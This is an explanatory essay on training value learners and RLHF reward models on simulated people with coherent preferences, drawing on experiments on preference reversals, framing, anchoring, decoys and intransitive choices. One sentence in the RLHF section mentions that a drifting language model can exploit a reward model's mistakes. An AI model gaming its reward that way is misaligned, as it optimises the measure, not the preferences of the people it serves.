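# Training AI on coherent simulated preferences when human preferences are inconsistent

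## Simulated people in the training of value learners

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from their choices, ratings, instructions or behaviour. Developers often train or test value learners on simulated people, which are programs that answer in place of a human. A simulated person usually has coherent preferences, meaning a single ranking of the options that contains no cycles and stays the same however the question is worded. Real people often lack such a ranking. Many of their preferences are constructed, which means people form them while answering rather than retrieving them from memory. Their choices can also shift with the wording or with the other options on offer. A learner trained only on coherent simulated people may therefore arrive at false coherence, an account of a person that is more consistent than the person's choices and judgments warrant.

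### Preferences and utility functions

Economists and philosophers describe preferences as a relation between pairs of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines strict preference and indifference in terms of "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers A to B if they consider A at least as good as B but do not consider B at least as good as A. They are indifferent if they consider each at least as good as the other.

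A person's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options A and B, they consider A at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, or both. If both, they are indifferent, which is different from being unable to compare the options. Someone who can't say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be better than, worse than, or exactly as bad as the extinction of the giant panda has incomplete preferences.

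Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also rules out the milder case of being indifferent between each adjacent pair of options in a series but preferring the first option to the last. For example, if each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the one before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but a drinker may still prefer the first cup to the last.

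A utility function gives each option a number, so that the person strictly prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive, a standard theorem in Columbia University's lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. If the preferences are complete and transitive, we can score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Someone who ranks tea over coffee over water gets the scores 3, 2 and 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so 30, 2 and 1 would work as well.

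A separate requirement is that two descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call this invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), and observe that theorists tend to assume it without stating it as an axiom. In their example of its failure, people chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Radiation was favoured over surgery by 18% of those who read survival rates and 44% of those who read the same statistics as death rates. Different people read the two versions, so the result shows a shift in a population but not which individuals would have switched.

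A utility function over treatments cannot reproduce this framing effect, because the treatments are identical in both versions. A function could reproduce the effect if it counted "surgery, described by deaths" and "surgery, described by survivors" as two options. But it would then rank treatments paired with descriptions, and a doctor could no longer use it to determine which treatment the patient wants.

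### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most widely used value learners are reward models, which give each outcome or answer one number. Developers train them to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. They are the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its scores served as the reward for training the agent.

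*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages of RLHF for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point, because a model that drifts can exploit the reward model's mistakes. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook (2025), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and connects it mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

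To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The log-odds of choosing A equal A's score minus the other option's. If this gap is 0, the person picks A 50% of the time. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, the comparisons determine only the gaps, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

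The formula does allow for inconsistency as random error. At a gap of 1, a person still picks the lower-scored answer 27% of the time. If three answers have equal scores, a person who compares each pair once will produce a circle a quarter of the time by chance, because two of the eight equally likely results are circular. But the gaps must add up. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the predicted rate for A over C is 88%. No set of scores fits a person who has those first two rates but reliably picks C over A.

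### Why developers simulate people

Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries and a good deal of waste in the early batches. Comparisons work best when they cover answers from the model in training or a close relative, so a team that changes its model may have to buy new ones. Lambert notes that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

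A program that simulates a person's preferences answers at once. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time for each experiment. That was tolerable for simple games, but it is much less so for a researcher who wants to run four algorithms on 200,000 prompts each, with fresh comparisons every time an algorithm changes the model.

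Simulation also gives the designer a known right answer. The designer builds a scoring rule, the ground-truth reward, into the simulated person and then measures how much of it the learner recovered. Nobody has such an answer for a real person, which is a good reason to simulate. The simulated person's preferences are coherent because the designer needs one fixed scoring rule to have one right answer to check against.

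### How developers build a simulated person

The simplest design is a scoring rule with no noise. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their human contractors, a "synthetic oracle" that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. Other developers add random noise to the choices. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, simulates feedback using a reward model based on the large language model Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The simulator scores each of two answers, turns the gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and draws the choice at random with that probability. The learner was a much smaller model, with nine billion parameters. With the paper's new algorithm, it needed fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match an older method that had used 200,000.

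The same simulator also judged the results, estimating how likely the trained model's answer was to beat the original model's on 1,000 fresh prompts. The tenfold saving therefore applies to learning this simulator's preferences. Asghari and colleagues expect it to carry over to people because the simulator is far larger than the learner and its choices are correspondingly complex.

That argument is about complexity, which is different from inconsistency. However complex its computation, the simulator gives each answer to a given prompt a single score, so the scores cannot rank those answers in a circle. If the original raters had circular preferences, the simulator's training had already turned them into scores plus random error before the learner received any choices. The simulator could still show framing effects, because it works on text and nothing in its form prevents it from scoring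 two wordings of the same answer differently.

A second design keeps the reward function and adds programmed errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, treats testing only with an ideal teacher as unrealistic. Its simulated teachers can overweight recent moments, skip questions, call similar clips equal, or give the wrong answer at a fixed rate. Calling similar clips equal breaks the transitivity of indifference, as in the coffee-cup example. The ground-truth reward stays intact, however, and the learner's score depends on it, as the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Every simulated error is therefore a departure from an existing ranking. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that human and scripted teachers disagreed in its tests, and concludes that benchmarks built on synthetic preferences may not be enough.

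In the newest design, a language model plays a user described in its prompt. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a household assistant that asks a user questions and writes down rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in the paper's simulations. Its prompt contained a written profile, labeled as its "COMPLETE set of preferences". The prompt also included instructions not to invent any others and to answer questions outside the profile with something like "no strong preference". A real person who had never thought about the matter might well form a preference on the spot.

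One of the source datasets for the profiles had 373 kitchen scenarios that depended on somebody's preference, and their labels conflicted because annotators wanted different things. Hyk and Saisubramanian replaced these labels with the preferences of one persona governed by 57 rules, who prefers ceramic plates to plastic ones and lasagna when the request is for pasta. For a second dataset, on tidying a house, they used the placement that annotators accepted most often as the user's preference. Merging the labels removes disagreement between people, which is different from inconsistency within one person, but it also makes it impossible to tell from the merged labels whether any single annotator was inconsistent.

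In a third dataset, the simulated user's preferences depend on the request. The user chooses Pepsi over Sprite when the request is for a soda, but the reverse when it is for a sweet drink. This dependence is itself a fixed rule that a learner can recover. Hyk and Saisubramanian acknowledge that they assume stable preferences and that their simulations test the recovery of a known profile, not its resemblance to real individuals.

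They also built an inconsistent user for a stress test. Its prompt tells the language model to contradict the profile, change its answers between turns, and sometimes say things like "It depends on my mood". The test treats all of this as misleading feedback that the assistant should resist, although a real person's preferences could depend on their mood.

### Two routes to false coherence

A learner may be unable to represent an inconsistency. For example, a reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent circular preferences, so it can only treat them as noise. More data from real people would not help, because the limitation comes from the form of the model. Whether a given form has this limitation is largely a mathematical question.

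A learner may instead be able to represent inconsistent preferences but be biased toward inferring consistent ones. The rules in Hyk and Saisubramanian's system are ordinary sentences, so one could read "the answer depends on how the robot asks". But the prompt used to generate the rules specifies clear directives that capture all of the user's preferences, and the simulated users in the system's tests had fixed profiles. In this system the bias comes from the design, whereas in a learner trained on thousands of simulated people it would be in the learned parameters, where it is harder to find.

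An invented example shows how much such an expectation can matter. A person answers the same question six times, picking A all three times under one wording and B all three times under another. The learner considers two explanations, that the person has a fixed preference or that the wording decides the answer, and both allow a 10% rate of slips. The answers are 729 times as probable if the wording decides (0.9³ / 0.1³). A learner that initially gave that explanation a 1 in 100 chance will now give it 88%. If past experience with simulated people had lowered the initial chance to 1 in 10,000, the same answers would raise it only to 7%, and the learner would still favor a fixed preference with three slips. A learner that cannot represent the inconsistency at all in effect starts with a chance of zero, which no number of answers can raise.

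A value learner should smooth over some inconsistency, because people make mistakes and a learner that treated every stray click as a deep preference would be useless. The empirical question is whether learners trained or tested on coherent simulated people smooth too much. When a real person's choices depend on the wording, the setting or the method of asking, such a learner might represent that dependence, or it might infer a ranking that the person does not have.

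## Experiments in which the question changes the choice

Two reasonable ways of asking people what they prefer can produce opposite answers. Psychologists showed this around 1970 using simple gambles. Later experiments found similar shifts when researchers changed the wording of a problem, mentioned an arbitrary number first, or added another option. Some of these effects have replicated much more reliably than others.

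### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (the average payoff over many plays). One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each. Anyone with a single ranking of the bets should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

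In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs, then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. Most of them (127) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The students were not indifferent when they chose. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average was 2.94. The ratings were just as high when the prices later contradicted the choice.

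The second experiment asked for buying prices instead. The third used real money, with 14 men who went through the choices and prices three times. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave final ones. These are the rates of reversal across all the pairs:

| Experiment | People | Price requested | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
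| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real bets | 56% | 11% |

The effect was weaker with buying prices because people stopped overpricing the long shots. As sellers they had asked for an average of $3.56 more than the expected value, but as buyers they offered about the expected value.

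Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of their interview with one man from the third experiment. He preferred the safe bet to the long shot all three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Given his final answers, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer without having played either bet. The experimenters put this kind of argument to the people who resisted changing their answers, and two of the eleven men they interviewed still refused to change them.

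Could these reversals be random slips, which is how a Bradley-Terry model would treat them? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this directly. Suppose that the safe bet is truly preferred with probability p, and that slips flip some of the choices and some of the price orderings, independently of each other. Let a be the share of cases in which choice and price both favour the safe bet, and d the share in which both favour the long shot. Let b be the share with the common reversal and c the share with the rare one. Then

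p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b 0.425, c 0.031 and d 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no combination of true preference and slip rates fits these data. The same was true of the other two experiments.

Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to discredit preference reversals as they applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists and people might behave oddly around them. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Other economists then raised the stakes, or put the cash on a desk in front of the participants,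 and still found a substantial number of reversals.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same effect on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safe bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and the long shot a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher selling price on the long shot.

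### Where the reversals come from

A reversal could mean that someone's preferences are circular, or that choosing and pricing produce different rankings. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by adding a sum of cash to the choices. For example, the man who chose the safe bet over the long shot, but priced the safe bet at 400 and the long shot at 550, could also be offered a choice between each bet and 475 points. If he takes the 475 over the long shot, he overpriced the long shot. If he takes the safe bet over the 475, he underpriced the safe bet. If he takes the long shot over the 475, and the 475 over the safe bet, his choices are circular.

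Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals in that experiment were circular. The other 90% came from the change in method, and overpricing of long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. So most people who reverse could have consistent choices and consistent prices, and a learner given only one kind of answer would encounter little inconsistency.

Slovic attributes the overpricing to compatibility, meaning that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone naming a price in dollars starts from the dollar prize and adjusts downward for the odds, usually by too little. If that is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. When experimenters offered prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%.

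The effect also occurs without gambling. In another test, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but they gave the later payment the higher cash price 75% of the time.

A study of highway safety programs produced an even larger gap. When people were asked to choose between two programs, 67% favoured the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of the preferences inferred from those numbers favoured the program that saved more lives. A value learner fitted to the choices would model people as putting safety first, whereas one fitted to the numbers would model them as wanting value for money. Each might predict new answers very well if they were collected the same way as its training data.

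### The same outcomes in different words

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same two programs described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. Only 22% of this group took the certain option.

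Each person saw only one version, as in the lung cancer example. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording, because 72 minus 22 is 50.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the wording sets a reference point from which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that each additional life saved or lost makes less difference to them than the one before. Saving 200 people then seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option. By the same reasoning, 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

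A less famous problem in the same paper shows inconsistency within individuals. The researchers gave 150 students two decisions side by side. In one, they could take a sure $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, they could accept a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When 86 other students saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

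The disease problem has replicated. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which dozens of research groups reran a common set of published experiments, tested it on more than 6,000 people and found an effect in the original direction but about half as large. That is still a big effect by the standards of psychology, but copying the 72% and 22% from 1981 would give a simulated person an unrealistically large framing effect.

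### Prices that start from an accident

In the experiments above, anyone who asks both questions can see the inconsistency. Work on arbitrary anchors (numbers that people consider just before they give their own) raises the more awkward possibility that a person's answers could be perfectly orderly and still reflect little underlying preference.

In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, described showing six products to 55 business students. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. The questions had real consequences, because a random device could make either answer binding. Here is what students with low, middling and high numbers were willing to pay on average for four of the products:

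| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The columns show how much the irrelevant number mattered. The top fifth would pay more than three times as much for a keyboard as the bottom fifth. But the prices in every row are in a sensible order, with the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. More than 95% of the students individually priced them in that order. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because each fifth contained only about eleven of the 55 students.

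One objection is that the students didn't know what these products were worth and took the number as a hint. The next experiments therefore used something people could sample in full, an unpleasant high-pitched noise played through headphones. After 132 participants had heard 30 seconds of it, some were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others were asked the same about 50 cents, and the rest were not asked. They all then named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to sounds of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for an average of 60 cents, and the 10-cent group asked for 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, in similar proportions. The gap between their prices did not shrink over nine rounds of hearing the noise and naming prices.

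Ariely and colleagues also found that the first number people considered kept affecting their prices after they had seen other numbers. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and, after each one, considered a different payment for hearing it again. Some considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and the rest considered the same amounts in reverse order. When they priced the third noise, those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, even though they had just considered 10. Those who had started at 10 asked for 45.

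Their explanation is that people begin with a wide range of acceptable prices. The first decision falls somewhere in that range, partly by accident, and later decisions stay consistent with it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average bottle of wine will pay more for a better one. A person who remembered all their earlier choices and cared about transitivity would never violate it, even if their first choice had been nearly arbitrary.

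Coherent answers therefore don't prove that a preference existed beforehand. Suppose a shopping assistant spends an afternoon asking someone what they would pay for twenty items, and the answers rise with quality and never contradict one another. The assistant's first question may have influenced all of those answers, yet more questions in the same session would only make it more confident that the valuations are stable. A better test would be to start with different randomly chosen numbers for different people, or for the same person on widely separated occasions.

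After one of the noise experiments, people ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that a carton of milk had spoiled. The anchor had no detectable effect on those rankings, although it had moved the prices by more than $2. A reward model that only had to rank wines against other wines might therefore avoid the problem, because the anchor does not change their order, but one that had to trade wine against money would still be affected. Anchors also affect choices that do not involve money. In another experiment, people traded minutes of noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, and those given an anchor of three minutes would tolerate roughly twice as much noise as those given an anchor of one minute.

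*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) presents three studies in which people seemed unsure whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these anchoring effects at full strength. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with gambles. Two years later Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reran the noise experiment and got a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. I would treat the threefold differences in the table as an upper limit at best. Even if the effect is smaller, consistency is an unreliable test as long as some starting points are arbitrary. But how often this would mislead a value learner is much less clear than the original experiments suggest.

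### Adding an option nobody wants

A person's choice between two options can also depend on a third option. One of the men in the 1971 gambling experiments said he viewed a long shot differently when he saw it alone, because "it wasn't being compared with something".

The attraction effect, also called asymmetric dominance, comes from adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a cheap laptop with a short battery life and an expensive one with a long battery life. The shop adds a third laptop that costs more than the expensive one and has a slightly shorter battery life. It's plainly worse than the expensive laptop, but its battery still lasts longer than the cheap one's. Hardly anyone buys the decoy, but the expensive laptop becomes more popular.

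If the shop instead adds a laptop with a longer battery life and a higher price than both, the one that was the most expensive becomes the middle option, and more people choose it. This compromise effect occurs without an inferior option.

Someone who always picks the highest option in a fixed ranking can't show either effect. Adding an option can reduce how often the expensive laptop is chosen, but can't increase it. Random error of the Bradley-Terry kind doesn't explain the effects either. In the usual extension of that model to three or more options, the odds between any two options depend only on their own scores, so a new option reduces the share of every existing option by the same proportion.

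The attraction effect depends heavily on presentation. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it typically appeared when every attribute was a number, but not when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. It is therefore doubtful that every simulated person should show the effect. It may matter when people choose between products in a table of figures, and much less when they choose between two paragraphs of text.

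People's preferences can also depend on whether they see options together or apart. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to a district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a drunk-driving conviction. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first higher, but those who saw them side by side preferred the second, presumably because 5,000 jobs is hard to evaluate without a comparison. A developer who switches from ratings of single answers to comparisons of pairs makes the same kind of change.

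### Are people constructing preferences or discovering them?

Slovic argues that these results show people building preferences as they answer. Their answers shift in directions that researchers can predict from the method, whereas errors should scatter if people were retrieving a stored ranking and making occasional slips. People asked for a price focus more on money, and people asked to choose focus more on whichever attribute seems most important and easiest to justify. Slovic's account covers options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It doesn't imply that people also build long-familiar preferences as they answer, such as a daily coffee drinker's liking for coffee.

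The experiments are stronger evidence against random noise than for construction. A person could have a stored value that each method distorts in its own way, as a faulty thermometer might always read two degrees high. We can correct a thermometer because we have better ones. For preferences, someone would have to say which method is accurate, and Slovic notes that calling a long shot "overpriced" doesn't settle this. The word means only that the price exceeds what the person's choices imply, so the price could be right and the choices wrong.

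Plott, whose 1979 attempt to eliminate preference reversals had failed, later offered a different way to identify the accurate answer. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but must discover them through practice and reflection, much as they learn other facts about their surroundings. Under this hypothesis, inconsistent answers in a one-off experiment are beginners' mistakes. Braga and Starmer (2005) point out in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* that the anomalies would then be errors in what people state and would not contradict standard theory.

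If Plott is right, a value learner that assumes coherence may infer the preferences its user would have with practice. That would still be a mistake, but a much less serious one than inferring a ranking that has no basis in the user's preferences.

Some market experiments support him. Reversals persisted when participants could trade their bets, but two teams eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Many other anomalies also become rarer as people gain experience of a repeated market. But a harsh penalty gives people a reason to become consistent whether or not they have discovered anything. They could eliminate the reversals by changing either their prices or their choices to match the other. Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer reported in 2009 that market experience eliminates some anomalies and creates new ones, which is hard to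 explain as simple discovery.

A sharper test of discovery is whether groups with similar tastes reach similar valuations from different starting points, as discovery predicts. Ariely and colleagues tested this by auctioning the unpleasant noise to 53 students in eight small markets. Everyone in a market first considered the same payment, either 10 cents or $1. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid. For a 60-second sound, bids averaged 67 cents in the markets that began with 10 cents and $2.11 in those that began with $1.

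Over nine rounds, bids within each market moved closer together, but the two sets of markets did not converge. In any one market, people appeared to gain experience and settle on a price, as Plott's hypothesis predicts. Only the comparison between markets showed that the price depended on the starting number. The experiment was small and the noise was a strange thing to trade, so it can't rule out that people discover their preferences over months or years with goods they care about.

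Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, observes that Kahneman and Tversky's early work treated departures from standard theory as errors that people would want to correct when they could. Kahneman's position later shifted, and he rejected a similar argument when Plott made it.

According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers take the middle position that people construct preferences when they are new to something, and that these can become more stable with experience. I find this the most plausible reading of the evidence, although it leaves open whether a different early experience would have led to a different stable preference. It also means that a user's preferences are unlikely to be equally coherent on every topic. An assistant might reasonably expect settled answers about a user's breakfast, but far less settled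 ones about a medical treatment the user first heard of that morning.

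## Experiments on circular preferences

A person's choices can be inconsistent even when every question has the same form and wording. Someone may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. One such circle is weak evidence of circular preferences, because people often answer differently when they face the same choice again, and the person may have made a mistake or changed their mind between questions. Researchers therefore ask each question many times, but they still disagree about how to interpret the answers.

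### Gambles that differ in small steps

The classic experiment is in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which starts from a rule that seems sensible. An employer cares mainly about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score, and otherwise the one with more experience. Three applicants have IQ scores of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. Under this rule, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

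Tversky designed five gambles to produce the same pattern:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The card for each gamble gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The 25-cent difference in prize between neighbouring gambles was obvious, but the difference in chances was hard to judge. Someone who ignored the difference in chances would choose the bigger prize in each neighbouring pair, from e up to a. When comparing a with e directly, however, the same person could easily see the difference in chances and might choose e.

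Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight who had mostly chosen the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but had preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

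Six of the eight participants had circular majority choices. The first participant chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Tversky's statistical test rejected a coherent majority ranking for five of the eight. Another participant described picking the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to circular choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

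Tversky noted that because he had selected the participants, the experiment could show that circular preferences occur but not how common they are. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern he had used for selection, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he shrank the steps in prize money.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants who had scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 students from a group of 36. Their choices formed circles in 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% he expected from random variation around a coherent ranking. None of the students had noticed the circles. When one was shown his own, he said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but he later called the rule behind them "a reasonable way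 to make choices".

### A person who changes rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a circle in someone's majority choices doesn't establish that their preferences are circular. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. Two-thirds of the time she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She explains that she always picks the nearer place, and that she teaches in different buildings on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her ranking by distance is consistent on any given day, and the circle appears only when the student combines her choices across days.

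The general version is a mixture model. At each moment a person has one strict ranking, but they may have a different one at the next moment. Three options allow six strict rankings, which give these answers:

| Ranking, best first | A over B | B over C | C over A | Number of yeses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes | 2 |
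| A, C, B | yes | no | no | 1 |
| B, A, C | no | yes | no | 1 |
| C, B, A | no | no | yes | 1 |

No ranking gives three yeses, because that would be a circle. If someone switches between rankings, their three choice rates add up to the average of the last column, weighted by how often they have each ranking. Therefore

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

In their 2011 paper, Regenwetter and colleagues cite work by Marschak in 1960 and Morrison in 1963 for these limits. With up to five options, if every set of three satisfies them in both directions, some mixture of rankings will reproduce all the choice rates exactly.

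Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 65% of the time each. The majority choices are circular, but the rates add up to 1.95 and pass the test. A person would produce these rates by using the first three rankings in the table 95% of the time, divided equally among them, and the other rankings 5% of the time, also divided equally. Three rates of 70% would add up to 2.1 and fail the test.

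The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the passing case. Given the first two rates, both 65%, it predicts that the person will choose A over C 78% of the time, but the true rate is 35%. A simulated person with one fixed set of scores and random error therefore behaves differently from someone who switches between rankings, even though neither ever has a circular preference.

Choices can also fail the test without looking circular. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70% has the majority ranking A, B, C. But the three rates in the formula are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 (the rate of picking C over A), which add up to 2.1, above the limit of 2. A mixture of rankings that matched the first two rates would have to put A above C at least 80% of the time, because A would rank below B only 10% of the time and B below C only 10%.

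### Why the verdict is disputed

Observed rates are estimates. Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%, for a total of 2.15. With 20 answers to each question, the standard error of that total is about 0.17, so the true total could easily be 2 or less.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits together. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded them, but only one, whose rates for a, d and e add up to 2.35, did so by a clearly significant margin. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about one such failure by chance among the 18 original volunteers. Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that Tversky's own test used the wrong reference distribution. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected this in 1985, and only one participant's majority circle was then significant.

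Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, this time without selecting them. The students chose among Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student significantly violated the limits in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third.

Bayesian methods give less reassuring results. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews four replications of Tversky's experiment, including the Illinois one. Bayesian analyses of these data had found strong evidence against the mixture model for about a quarter of the participants. A significance test rejects the mixture model only if the data would be very unlikely under it, whereas the Bayesian analyses test whether a model without its limits predicts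 the data better. One replication used selected participants, so a quarter may be too high for people in general. For five of Tversky's participants, a model with a coherent majority ranking and a model with circular preferences both fit acceptably, and twenty answers per question are too few to decide between them.

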